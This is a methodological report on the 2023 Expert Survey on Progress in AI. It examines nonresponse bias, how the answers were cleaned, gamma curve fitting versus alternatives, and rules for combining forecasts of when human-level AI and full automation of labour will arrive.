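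Any limit on the gap between respondents' and non-respondents' views is hard to justify. Horowitz and Manski (1995) note that, except in special cases, a single figure requires "untestable assumptions about the distribution of the missing data". A limit on the gap is a weaker assumption, but it is also untestable. Weights don't avoid the problem. Dominitz and Manski show that if an analyst knows nothing about the non-respondents' views, knowing the respondents' age or region does not narrow the bounds. Such details help only if they justify a tighter limit for some groups than for others.

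### What 2,778 answers are worth

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, writes the same error in another way. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the difference between the respondents' mean and the true mean is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that responded, and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, which measures their spread. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person responded (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the two are unrelated, ρ is close to zero and so is the error.

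The formula shows how large a truly random sample would be just as accurate. A random sample of k people from a large population has a typical error of σ/√k. Setting this equal to Meng's error gives

k = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

If f = 0.15 and the correlation between responding to the ESPAI and people's answers is only 0.05, k is about 70. The 2,778 responses would then be about as informative as those from a random sample of 70 researchers who all replied.

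A random sample of 70 people is still fairly good. Suppose the probabilities that people give for HLMI by 2047 have a standard deviation of 35 points. A correlation of 0.05 then means a gap of about 5 points between respondents and non-respondents, and an error of about 4 points in the average. The ten-point gap in the earlier example corresponds to a correlation of 0.10 and a random sample of 17 people.

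Nonresponse bias does the most damage to the claim to precision. With 1,714 HLMI answers, chance alone would typically move the average by less than one point. A bootstrap interval measures only this chance error, so it would be narrow, and a bias of 4 points would put the true average well outside it. Collecting more answers in the same way shrinks the interval without removing the bias. Meng sums this up as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election, where polls gathered opinions from about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. A correlation of −0.005 between supporting Trump and saying so to a pollster would make those opinions about as informative as a random sample of 400 voters.

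We can't calculate ρ from the ESPAI itself to check whether 0.05 is a reasonable guess, because everyone in the data responded. Meng calculates it for election polls once the votes are counted, but there will be no equivalent count of all AI researchers' opinions. The shortage of respondents in Asia offers a rough comparison. On the figures used for weighting, the correlation between responding and being in Asia is about −0.06. A correlation of 0.05 with HLMI forecasts would therefore mean that people's views affected their decision to respond nearly as strongly as their region did. That is possible, but it seems unlikely given how vague the invitation was.

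### Learning from reluctant respondents

Some respondents nearly didn't respond, and their answers may be a guide to those of people who never did.

The best way to find them is to vary the reward at random. Because the groups start out alike, their average answers should match if responding has nothing to do with opinion. If they don't match, there is nonresponse bias in at least one group. The comparison also shows what the people who needed the money think. Imagine that 10% of an unpaid group respond and give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, while 15% of a paid group respond and average 48%. Assuming that everyone who would answer for nothing would also answer for $50, the extra 5% must average

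(0.15 × 48% − 0.10 × 50%) / 0.05 = 44%.

The October 2023 pilot was too small for this. With 1,000 people in each group and the invented response rates above, the 44% would have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 14 percentage points. An analyst could also use only the answers received before the organisers extended the offer to the unpaid group.

A selection model uses this kind of information to estimate the average for everyone. It has one equation for whether a person responds and another for what they would answer, and it allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be related. It requires a variable that affects the chance of responding but not the answer, which a randomly assigned reward can provide. It also requires an assumption about how answers change as people become more reluctant to respond. In the ESPAI, that assumption would have to extend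 from the keenest 15% of researchers to the other 85%.

In the Norwegian survey, the best reward, a one-in-ten or slightly smaller chance of winning about $110, raised the response rate from 45.7% to 51.6% but made the bias worse. The population earned an average of $3,096 a month before the lockdown. People who took part without a reward had earned $3,666, and Dutz and colleagues estimate that those who took part only because of the reward had earned $6,806. An analyst who assumed that the remaining nonrespondents resembled the second group would have moved the estimate further from the truth. When Dutz and colleagues tried existing methods for handling this kind of selection, the resulting ranges were either very wide or far from the registers' figures.

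Dutz and colleagues' explanation is that some non-participants saw the invitation and decided the reward was too small, while others never saw it. These two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, and rewards and reminders also changed the make-up of the sample in opposite directions. A model they built to treat the two groups separately came closer to the truth. AI surveys presumably have both groups too, but the ESPAI's records don't show which non-participants read the invitation and refused, as Hubert Dreyfus did with an earlier survey, and which never saw it.

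Comparing early with late respondents is easier, because it needs only the date of each answer and the dates of the reminders. If the average falls from 50% among people who replied at once to 46% among those who replied after the last reminder, the analyst might guess that the average would have been lower still among people who never replied. To do so, the analyst must assume that non-respondents resemble the last people to reply more than the first. In the 2023 ESPAI, most people received their invitation on 15 October and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and the survey closed on the 24th. Even the slowest respondents in this group replied within nine days, and their delay may reflect how busy they were more than what they thought.

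In Norway the two approaches would have conflicted, since reminders and money brought in different kinds of people. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) offers a method for follow-up that wasn't randomised and promotes it mainly as needing less data than the alternatives. For a survey like the ESPAI, though, randomising is easy because the organisers already send every invitation through the same software. If they had split the whole 2023 mailing list between two rewards and kept the rewards different until the survey closed, the 14-point standard error in the example would have fallen to about 5.

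## From typed answers to a curve for each respondent

Some answers to the 2023 survey make no sense as forecasts, such as a 40% chance within 10 years but a 20% chance within 20. Before fitting curves, the analysts had to decide which answers to keep and how to handle words like "never".

### Cleaning the answers

Grace and colleagues began with 17,793 answers from 2,752 people, counting everything a person typed about one milestone as one answer. They removed the following:

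| Reason for removal | Answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall as the years pass | 555 | 206 |
| Probabilities add up to 100%, and the same person gave falling ones elsewhere | 117 | 67 |
| No number for a probability | 21 | not reported |
| No number for a year | 95 | not reported |
| Incomplete | 568 | 185 |

If these groups don't overlap, they contain 1,356 answers, or 7.6% of the total. In 2022 the same filters removed 219 of 5,218 answers, or 4.2%.

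The rule about answers that add up to 100% is meant for people who misread the fixed-years form. Respondents were supposed to enter running totals (the chance within 10 years, within 20, within 50), but some seem to have divided 100% between three periods. For a task that AI will probably manage soon, such a person might type 60%, 30% and 10%, which the filter for falling probabilities removes. For a harder milestone, the same person might type 10%, 30% and 60%, meaning running totals of 10%, 40% and 100%. This answer looks valid because the numbers rise, and a respondent who understood the form could also believe 10%, 30% and 60%. Grace and colleagues therefore removed such an answer only if the person had given falling probabilities to another question.

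Some answers from people who misread the question will have survived this rule, and they make the forecast later than it should be. Misreaders who expect a milestone soon give falling probabilities, which the analysts remove. Misreaders who expect it late give rising probabilities that are too low, and those stay in unless the person gives falling ones on another question. People gave six or seven answers each on average, so most misreaders probably gave falling probabilities at least once. But the misreading may have been common. If all 206 people with falling probabilities had the fixed-years form, they were about 15% of everyone who got that form.

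The paper describes these exclusions twice in the same appendix, with different counts. The first account has 206 people with falling probabilities and 67 whose answers added up to 100%, while the second has 196 and 7. Perhaps the second account is left over from an earlier draft. The disputed answers are too few to change a headline date, since the rule about adding up to 100% removed under 1% of the total, but anyone trying to reproduce the cleaning won't know which counts to match.

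The paper has other small errors. It reports 1,714 usable answers on HLMI, but its chart of the two formats shows 875 and 837, which add up to 1,712. It also describes subtracting 2023 from any "fixed-years" answer between 2000 and 3000, to correct for people who typed a calendar year. This must refer to the fixed-probabilities form, because only that form asks for years. The correction would turn a genuine answer of 2,500 years into 477, though few people are likely to have meant 2,500.

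### Questions never shown and questions skipped

Most respondents have no answer on FAOL, mainly because the software showed the question to only a random subset of them. Statisticians would call answers missing for this reason missing at random by design. The selection didn't depend on anyone's opinions, so the people who saw the question should resemble those who didn't. The smaller sample makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

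Item nonresponse occurs when a person sees a question but doesn't answer it. All but one of the questions were optional. Respondents most often skipped the question that asked the fixed-probabilities group when machines could do an AI researcher's job, but 90.3% of those who saw it answered.

A skipped or half-finished answer can reflect an opinion. Someone who thinks HLMI will never become 90% likely might leave the last box empty instead of typing "never", and the analysts would then discard a sceptic's answer as incomplete. Other people skip boxes because they just want to finish. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made every question compulsory in their 2018 survey, but some respondents noticed that they could get past a three-part question by entering one number, and left the other boxes blank.

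Suppose the analysts lost 7.6% of the answers on HLMI, and the people who gave them would have put the chance of HLMI by 2047 20 percentage points lower than everyone else did. Under the formula for nonresponse bias, including them would lower the average by 0.076 × 20, or about 1.5 percentage points.

### "Never" as a number

Some people on the fixed-probabilities form typed "never" or "infinity" where it asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues kept these answers and replaced the word with 100,000,000. (In 2022 they had used the largest number that any other respondent typed.) The effect is easy to see in the averages of the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates:

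| Years until a chance of | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 5 | 508,000 | 40 |
| 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 784,000 | 70 |
| 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 1,010,000 | 100 |

Just four people can account for the mean of 457,000 years. There were 875 answers to this version of the HLMI question, and

4 × 100,000,000 / 875 = 457,143.

The other 871 people add almost nothing to the mean. If the analysts had coded "never" as a billion years, the mean would have been about 4.6 million. Removing the "never" answers wouldn't make the mean a useful summary. Nobody can have answered "never" to the 50% question about HLMI, because a single such answer would have pushed the mean above 100,000 years. Yet the mean for that question is still 65 times the median, and a single answer of a million years is enough to add more than 1,100 years to it.

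A mean of probabilities doesn't have this problem, because every probability is between 0% and 100%. Four people are 0.23% of the 1,714 who answered on HLMI, so even if all four changed their probability for 2050 from 100% to 0%, the average would fall by only 0.23 percentage points. Changing the code from 100 million to a billion changes the average by far less, and Grace and colleagues found that the value made no difference to their results.

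Other survey teams have excluded such answers. In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated anything above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of their curves. For the most demanding scenarios, in which AI can do 99% of human tasks, that removed 15 of 164 people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, excluded forecasts of 9,999 years or more. Dropping these answers has a bigger effect than the choice of number to represent them. If the other 149 people in the 2018 survey gave an average chance of 50% by some year, adding the 15 sceptics at 0% would lower it to 45%. The ESPAI's approach is better because its number, though it looks arbitrary, keeps the sceptics in the sample.

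### What three points establish

Respondents never saw the curves that analysts later drew from their answers. Adamczewski thinks it may be better not to draw curves if the aim is to report one question in one format. On the fixed-years form, for example, the median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Reporting these medians requires no assumptions about what people would have said for other years.

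Answers are hard to combine when they refer to different years. Mira, the invented researcher from the start of this report, used the fixed-probabilities form and has points at 2029, 2043 and 2083. A colleague who used the fixed-years form has points at 2033, 2043 and 2063. An analyst who wants to average their probabilities for 2050 has no point for either of them at that year. The same problem arises when pooling HLMI with FAOL, because their longest horizons differ, and when comparing survey rounds, because "within 10 years" meant 2032 in one round and 2033 in the next.

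Many different curves fit Mira's answers. Mira typed 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2083, so the probability for 2050 must be between 50% and 90%. Between those two points, the curve can follow any path that never falls. Mira might expect a burst of progress in the late 2040s, or almost none until 2080. Before 2029 the curve can lie anywhere between 0% and 10%, and after 2083 anywhere between 90% and 100%.

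*On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) considers an expert who gives a median and quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles), and makes the stronger assumption that the expert's distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Infinitely many distributions still fit those answers, including three that behave very differently at the extremes. The usual remedy is to ask for a percentile further out, such as the 90th, and the fixed-probabilities form already does this.

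The fixed-years form has no such safeguard, and this matters most for FAOL. The form's last question is about 2073, 50 years ahead. The median answer for that date was 10%, and at least 15% of respondents typed 0%, so they must have typed 0% for the two earlier dates as well. Three zeros fit any curve that stays at zero until 2073, whether it starts rising in 2080 or in the year 5000. In the published forecast, the 50% date for FAOL is 2116, 43 years after the last date on the form. For about half the sample, then, the probabilities behind that date come from the analyst's choice of curve, guided only by the answers up to 2073.

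Instead of fitting a curve to each respondent, an analyst can fit one smooth line to everyone's answers. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues drew such a line beside their main forecast using LOESS, which estimates the line's height at each year from nearby points. But a single line can't show how much individuals disagree, and it leaves no individual curves to combine in other ways.

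### Fitting a gamma curve

For the main forecast, the ESPAI analysts have used the gamma distribution since 2016. Its density, which gives the relative likelihood that the milestone arrives t years from now, is

f(t) = t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k).

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The shape k determines how the chance of arrival changes over time. If k is above 1, the chance starts low and rises each year that the milestone hasn't arrived. If k is below 1, the chance starts high and declines. The scale θ, measured in years, stretches or squeezes the curve without changing its shape. Adding up the density from zero to t gives the cumulative curve F(t).

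The analysts choose k and θ by least squares. For each of the three points, they take the difference between the typed probability pᵢ and the height of the curve at that year, square it, and add up the squares:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

A computer then searches for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible. For Mira's answers (10% by year 6, 50% by year 20, 90% by year 60), the result is roughly k = 1.5 and θ = 17.5 years. The fitted curve gives 12%, 48% and 92% at those years, and 62% in 2050. Mira might well accept those figures as a fair summary of the answers.

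The 2016 paper doesn't explain why it uses a gamma distribution, and Adamczewski found no justification in the later ones. A gamma distribution would make sense if, for example, HLMI required a known number of breakthroughs and each came at random after an average wait of θ years, because the total wait would then follow that distribution. But no one has shown that AI researchers think this way. Adamczewski thinks an analyst may override what experts said if there is a strong theoretical case for a particular shape, but there isn't one here.

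### Where the gamma curve fails

With only two numbers to adjust, a gamma curve can usually be made to pass through two points, but the third falls wherever the shape puts it. The problem is easiest to see with k = 1, the exponential distribution, which has only one number to adjust. It describes an event that is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and its cumulative curve is

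F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ).

Take a respondent who says 50% by year 20 and 90% by year 150. An exponential curve through the first point halves the remaining doubt every 20 years. By year 150 it has done so seven and a half times, and

F(150) = 1 − (1/2)^7.5 = 99.4%.

The respondent gave a 10% chance that the milestone would take longer than 150 years, but the curve gives about 0.5%. An exponential curve through the year-150 point matches that answer but gives a 26% chance of reaching the milestone by year 20, instead of the respondent's 50%.

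| Curve | 10% reached after | By year 20 | By year 50 | By year 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential through the 50% point | 3 years | 50% | 82% | 99.4% |
| Exponential through the 90% point | 7 years | 26% | 54% | 90% |
| Gamma through both points | 4 months | 50% | 69% | 90% |

A gamma curve with k of about 0.4 passes through both points, but it reaches 10% after only four months. If the respondent had typed 10 years for the 10% chance, no gamma curve could come close to all three answers.

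Some real answers are like this. Adamczewski shows nine gamma fits to fixed-probabilities answers, chosen to represent the worse half of the data. The median fit is acceptable. In the worst ones, the curve passes through two of the typed points and misses the third, which is always the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. That multiplies the respondent's odds by 777, a change that would turn 50% into more than 99.8%.

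Least squares causes this pattern because it counts a miss of ten percentage points the same wherever it happens. A curve that overshoots the 90% point can't go above 100%, so the miss adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the sum of squares. Missing the 50% point by 30 percentage points would add 0.09. When no gamma curve fits all three answers, the one with the smallest sum often fits an outer answer poorly.

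Adamczewski argues that the right measure is the log loss:

L = −Σ [pᵢ log(p̂ᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the typed probability, p̂ᵢ is the fitted one and Σ means adding up over the three points. It is lowest when the two are equal, and the penalty for a miss is the amount by which it exceeds that minimum. Fitting 60% to a typed 50% has a penalty of 0.020. Fitting 99.98% to a typed 90% is also a miss of ten points, but its penalty is 0.527, about 26 times as large.

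The rationale comes from information theory. At each point, the respondent's beliefs assign one probability to the milestone having arrived by then and another to it not having arrived. The penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the typed and fitted versions of these two probabilities, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. Adamczewski offers this as an intuition, not a proof, since the aim is to match points on a curve rather than to compare pairs of probabilities. In practice, log loss avoids the extreme misses. By Adamczewski's informal estimate, least squares fits more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly, while most of the others come out about the same under either rule.

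Log loss, however, handles answers of "never" badly. Suppose a respondent gives year 30 for a 10% chance, year 100 for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance, and "never" is coded as year 100,000,000. Under least squares, the gamma curve passes through the first two points and reaches 90% in about 240 years, so it overrides the "never" but keeps the near-term views. Log loss imposes an enormous penalty on a curve that is almost certain by year 100,000,000. The best-fitting gamma curve then gives roughly 30% at both year 30 and year 100, which misrepresents the only part of the answer that matters for this century. An analyst who switches to log loss should also change how "never" is coded.

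### Curves that match every point

Adamczewski prefers to replace the gamma distribution with the flexible curves, which use interpolation to fit a simple, smooth path through all three points and could do the same for more points. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it draws the curve between the points or beyond the last one.

Hadlock and Bickel's *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (2017) describes a published alternative, a family of curves that an analyst can write down from the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles without any fitting. A University of Texas poster with the same title adds that the version with only a lower limit can closely approximate gamma and Weibull curves, so little would change for respondents whom a gamma curve already suits. The method needs percentiles placed symmetrically around the median, which the fixed-probabilities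 form supplies. Someone who typed 22%, 50% and 77% on the other form would need a different method.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* criticises earlier surveys for using gamma curves that don't fully capture the answers. It combines two published families of distributions instead. It first tries the metalog, a very adaptable distribution that analysts also build from percentiles. If the result fails the paper's checks and the respondent used the fixed-probabilities form, it tries the Johnson curves. Free software is available for both, so a future ESPAI analysis wouldn't have to depend on a paid service.

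The answers may not be precise enough to justify an exact fit. According to *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, experts can often judge probabilities only to the nearest five percentage points. If Mira's "90%" could as easily have been 88% or 92%, a curve that gives 92% doesn't misrepresent Mira's view, and forcing it through 90% treats a round number as precise. This is a fair defence of the typical gamma fit, but rounding can't justify a fit that turns 90% into 99.98%.

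Adamczewski also tried two better-known families. The Weibull distribution has two adjustable numbers, like the gamma, and its cumulative curve is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k).

For the respondent who said 50% by year 20 and 90% by year 150, a Weibull curve through both points reaches 10% after ten months, compared with four months for the gamma curve. At year 50 the Weibull gives 70% and the gamma 69%. Adamczewski concluded after extensive experiments that the generalised gamma can't match every set of three points, even though it has three adjustable numbers, but has no proof and asks readers to send one. Neither the Weibull nor the generalised gamma made much difference to the combined forecast, whether Adamczewski fitted the curves by least squares or by log loss.

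### Why the forecast hardly moves

Adamczewski ran many other variations and found that the choice of curve family made no dramatic difference in any of them. This needs explaining, because some of the individual fits are bad.

Part of the explanation is that most of the fits are good, so averaging dilutes the bad ones. If 15% of the fitted curves were ten points too high in the same year and the rest were exactly right, the average would be 1.5 points too high, which would move the 50% date for HLMI by a year or two. The real effect should be smaller because the large errors fall in different years for different respondents. For example, one respondent's 90% point is 50 years away and another's is 150.

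Small errors also cancel out across respondents, because in any given year some of their curves are too high and others are too low. Mira's gamma curve, for example, is two points too high at year 6, two too low at year 20 and two too high at year 60.

The remaining reason is that the analysts combine the curves by averaging probabilities. Moving one person from 90% to 99.98% multiplies that person's odds by 777 but adds only ten percentage points to the probability, which changes an average of 1,714 people by less than a hundredth of a point. Adamczewski is right that least squares can badly distort what an individual said, but it measures errors in probability, the same units the analysts then average. An analyst who combined odds instead would have much more reason to worry about the choice between least squares and log loss.

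This stability doesn't mean the curves are accurate for years that no one was asked about. Gamma, Weibull and flexible curves all rise smoothly from the last typed point towards 100%, so they can give similar probabilities of FAOL by 2116 without any evidence that the respondents would give those probabilities.

Adamczewski isn't fully satisfied with the explanation either. Charts of the differences between the typed and fitted probabilities show that several kinds of gamma fit err mostly in one direction, and errors like that shouldn't cancel. In most cases about 80% of the differences are close to zero, which helps explain why the effect on the combined curves is small. But Adamczewski writes, "I still do not fully understand why the effect" is so small, and has not done a more rigorous analysis.

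## Combining many forecasts into one

Once every respondent has a curve, the analyst has to combine the 1,714 HLMI curves into one. Grace and colleagues average the respondents' probabilities at each year. Other rules are just as simple, and some give very different forecasts from the same curves.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Adamczewski distinguishes two ways to combine everyone's curves, named for their directions on a chart with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side. Vertical aggregation combines the probabilities the curves give for a chosen year, and horizontal aggregation combines the years in which the curves reach a chosen probability.

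Take three invented researchers who disagree about HLMI:

| | Chance by 2050 | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 2150 |
| Ben | 30% | 2070 |
| Carla | 95% | 2035 |

Averaging the probabilities gives a 42% chance by 2050, while averaging the years gives a 50% chance by 2085. These points are on two different curves. Ben gives a 50% chance by 2070, and if Ana and Carla give 8% and 99% by that year, the average probability is already 52%. The averaged probabilities therefore pass 50% shortly before 2070, about 15 years earlier than the averaged years do.

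In symbols, let Fᵢ(t) be respondent i's probability for year t, and let Qᵢ(p) be the first year in which that respondent's curve reaches the probability p. With n respondents, the mean of probabilities, which statisticians also call the linear pool, is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

Averaging the years, or quantile averaging, is

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n.

Both formulas give every respondent equal weight. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes how weather forecasters can do better by giving more weight to sources that have been accurate before. Survey respondents have no such track record on HLMI, because it has not happened yet.

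The two averages differ most when people disagree. Suppose one person expects HLMI around 2040 and another around 2100, each with a bell-shaped forecast and a standard deviation of ten years. Both give it a 2% chance of arriving between 2060 and 2080. Averaging their probabilities keeps that 2% and gives a forecast with two humps. Averaging their years gives a single bell centred on 2070, with a 68% chance of arrival in those two decades. Taylor and Meng (2023) illustrate the effect with a similar pair of curves in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*. As a compromise, they suggest averaging along a slanted line, with the angle chosen from past data.

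Averaging years fails in the ESPAI because a few huge answers determine the result. The mean of the answers to the fixed-probabilities form, which is a horizontal average, puts a 50% chance of HLMI at about the year 3333. The geometric mean of years would reduce the influence of the huge answers, but a single answer of zero years would make it zero. Adamczewski found the median to be the only usable way of combining years.

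### The geometric mean of odds

Another vertical rule works with odds. At each year the analyst converts every probability to odds, multiplies them all together and takes the nth root:

O(t) = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)).

The combined probability is O(t) / (1 + O(t)). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so some writers describe the rule that way.

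The odds for Ana, Ben and Carla in 2050 are 0.0204, 0.429 and 19. Their product is 0.166 and its cube root is 0.55, so the combined probability is 0.55 / 1.55, or 35%. Now suppose Ana had said 0.01% instead of 2%.

| Rule | 2%, 30%, 95% | 0.01%, 30%, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 42% | 42% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 35% | 9% |

Ana's forecast changed from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,000. If she has strong evidence that HLMI can't arrive by 2050, the combined forecast should fall a long way, but the mean barely moves. If she is only being emphatic, then with the geometric mean of odds, one careless number can outweigh two other people's forecasts. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean of odds appealing in theory but would use it only where extreme forecasts should be taken at face value. It is hard to take them at face value in a survey that takes about 16 minutes,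 because few respondents will have worked out whether they mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum essay, makes a different objection, using an example that is easy to adapt to dates. Suppose three experts forecast whether HLMI will arrive before 2040, from 2040 to 2060, or later or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Together the forecasts favour no period, so each period should get a third, which is the result of averaging the probabilities. The geometric mean of odds gives each period 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. It also gives HLMI a 67.5% chance by 2060, although the two periods before 2060 add up to only 65%. An analyst can avoid this contradiction by combining only the cumulative curves and subtracting to get the chance for each period, but the answer then depends on which probabilities the analyst chose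 to combine.

The rule breaks down on the 2023 data. If one respondent's probability is exactly 0%, the product of the odds is zero and so is the combined forecast, whatever the other 1,713 people said. A single 100% makes the combined forecast 100%, and if both are present the result is undefined. Adamczewski found fitted probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in nearly every year. Computer rounding causes some of these. A standard program can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so very high forecasts become 100% sooner than equally extreme low ones become 0%. Better programming could fix the rounding, but not the answers of people who typed 0% or 100% themselves.

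### Limiting extreme answers

An analyst can rescue the geometric mean of odds by winsorising, which means replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. With limits of 10% and 90%, Ana's 0.01% becomes 10% and Carla's 95% becomes 90%. The choice of limits then largely determines the result:

| Limits | Geometric mean of odds for 0.01%, 30%, 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 43% |
| 1% and 99% | 30% |
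| 0.1% and 99.9% | 17% |
| None | 9% |

A larger sample doesn't remove this dependence if many people give extreme answers. On the fixed-years form, at least 15% of respondents entered 0% for FAOL by 2073. When 15% of the forecasts are at the lower limit, lowering that limit tenfold multiplies the combined odds by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.7, and lowering it from 1% to 0.01% would halve them.

Adamczewski therefore rejects winsorising for a headline result but uses it to explore the data. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits at odds of about 1 to 10. The same is true of the three invented forecasts, where the top row of the table gives 43% and the mean is 42%. Using the mean is thus roughly like treating every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%. Adamczewski considers this extreme, and points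 out that the survey asks half its respondents for the years of a 10% and a 90% chance. It would be odd to ask about those probabilities and then distrust any forecast beyond them.

### Why the median is the same in both directions

Ben has the middle probability for 2050 (30%) and the middle year for a 50% chance (2070), so both directions give points on Ben's curve. Adamczewski suspected that the two directions always agree but had no proof, and asked readers for a proof or a counterexample.

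The proof needs only counting. Choose any year t and any probability p. A respondent's probability at year t is at least p exactly when the respondent's year for p is no later than t:

Fᵢ(t) ≥ p exactly when Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.

For example, Ben and Carla both give HLMI at least a 30% chance by 2050, so they are also the two people whose curves reach 30% no later than 2050. The number of respondents who meet the condition on the left therefore always equals the number who meet the one on the right.

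Suppose the number of respondents is odd, say 2m + 1. The median probability at year t is at least p exactly when at least m + 1 people have a probability of p or more at year t. The median year for p is t or earlier exactly when at least m + 1 people have a year for p of t or earlier. The same people meet both conditions, so the median probability first reaches p in the median year for p. This is true for every t and p, so the two curves are identical. The argument also covers people whose curves never reach p, if their year counts as later than all others.

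With an even number of respondents, 2m, there are two middle values, and the usual practice of averaging them breaks the equality. With only two respondents, the median calculated this way is the mean, so it goes wrong as the mean did for the pair who expected HLMI around 2040 and 2100. The equality holds if the analyst takes the lower of the two middle probabilities and the later of the two middle years, because both then require m + 1 people and the proof works as before. Taking the higher probability and the earlier year also works. With 1,714 curves, the two middle values are usually too close to tell apart on a chart.

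Statisticians had already published the result when Adamczewski asked about it. In *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), Hora and colleagues showed that the two medians are equivalent "under certain conditions". Taylor and Meng proved it for any odd number of forecasts, and found that taking the median along a slanted line also gives the same curve.

### Mean and median on the 2023 answers

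Adamczewski compared the mean and the median using the same gamma curves for HLMI, FAOL and the survey's four occupations. In all six cases, the median curve gives a lower chance than the mean in the early years and a higher one in the late years, so it concentrates more of the probability in a shorter period.

The early part of this pattern also appears in the raw answers to the fixed-years form, where no fitted curve is involved:

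| Probability within | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 20 years | 35% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 55% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

When most people give a low probability, the few who give a high one raise the mean but not the median. For much later dates, most people give probabilities close to 100%, and the remaining sceptics lower the mean. The last date on the form is too early to show this second effect.

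The effect is stronger for FAOL because opinion is more divided. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves are very low and a minority are high. For 2080 and 2100, the curves cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and by 2500 most of the curves are near 100%, but a substantial minority are still low enough to pull the mean down. HLMI forecasts are also lopsided, but they never split into two clusters.

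When forecasts fall into two clusters, the median can rise very quickly as it moves from one to the other. Suppose six of ten respondents give FAOL a 2% chance by 2080 and the other four give it 95%. The mean is 39% and the median is 2%. For 2120, six respondents give 98% and four give 5%. The mean rises to 61%, but the median jumps to 98%, although only two of the ten people changed clusters. A steep median curve can therefore reflect a few respondents near the middle of the ranking, so it isn't good evidence that the group is confident about the timing.

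The mean has a different weakness here, in that 39% looks like the view of someone who is unsure, though none of the ten people is. It is the probability you would get, on average, by picking a respondent at random and adopting their forecast. Averaging the probabilities would therefore be correct if you thought that exactly one respondent was right and had no idea which.

### Averages of good forecasts

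A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that an average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated unless the forecasts are all the same.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two experts each have a clue that points the right way 80% of the time. The clues go wrong independently of each other. An expert whose clue points to "yes" says 80%, and one whose clue points to "no" says 20%, so both experts are calibrated. When both say 80%, each clue multiplies the even starting odds by 4, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the event happens 94% of the time. The average of their forecasts is 80%, which is too cautious.

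The median and the geometric mean of odds are also 80%, so switching to either doesn't help. *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work extends the result to every rule that keeps the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts.

For a forecast of a date, the same caution makes the curve too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove this in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. Over many events, the heights of a calibrated forecaster's curve at the years the events happened are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The height of the averaged curve is the average of the forecasters' heights. Unless those heights always rise and fall together, some of the variation cancels, so the variance drops below 1/12 and the averaged heights bunch around the middle. Real dates then fall near the centre of the averaged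 forecast more often than they should.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, explains that averaging calibrated forecasts produces a distribution that is too wide, and that the excess width grows as the forecasts disagree more. If ESPAI respondents were calibrated, the mean curve for HLMI would be much too wide, with its 20% date of 2031 too early and its 80% date of 2110 too late.

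But there's little reason to think the respondents are calibrated. In Adamczewski's combined forecast for HLMI and FAOL, a quarter of the curves are at about 100% by 2103 and another quarter are at 25% or below. If full automation isn't feasible by then, a quarter of the sample will have been practically certain and wrong. Grace and colleagues point out that when answers differ this much, only a limited number can be close to the truth. Gneiting and Ranjan note that individual forecasts are often too narrow, and that averaging works well partly because it widens them. If respondents are overconfident, the width of the mean curve may be an advantage.

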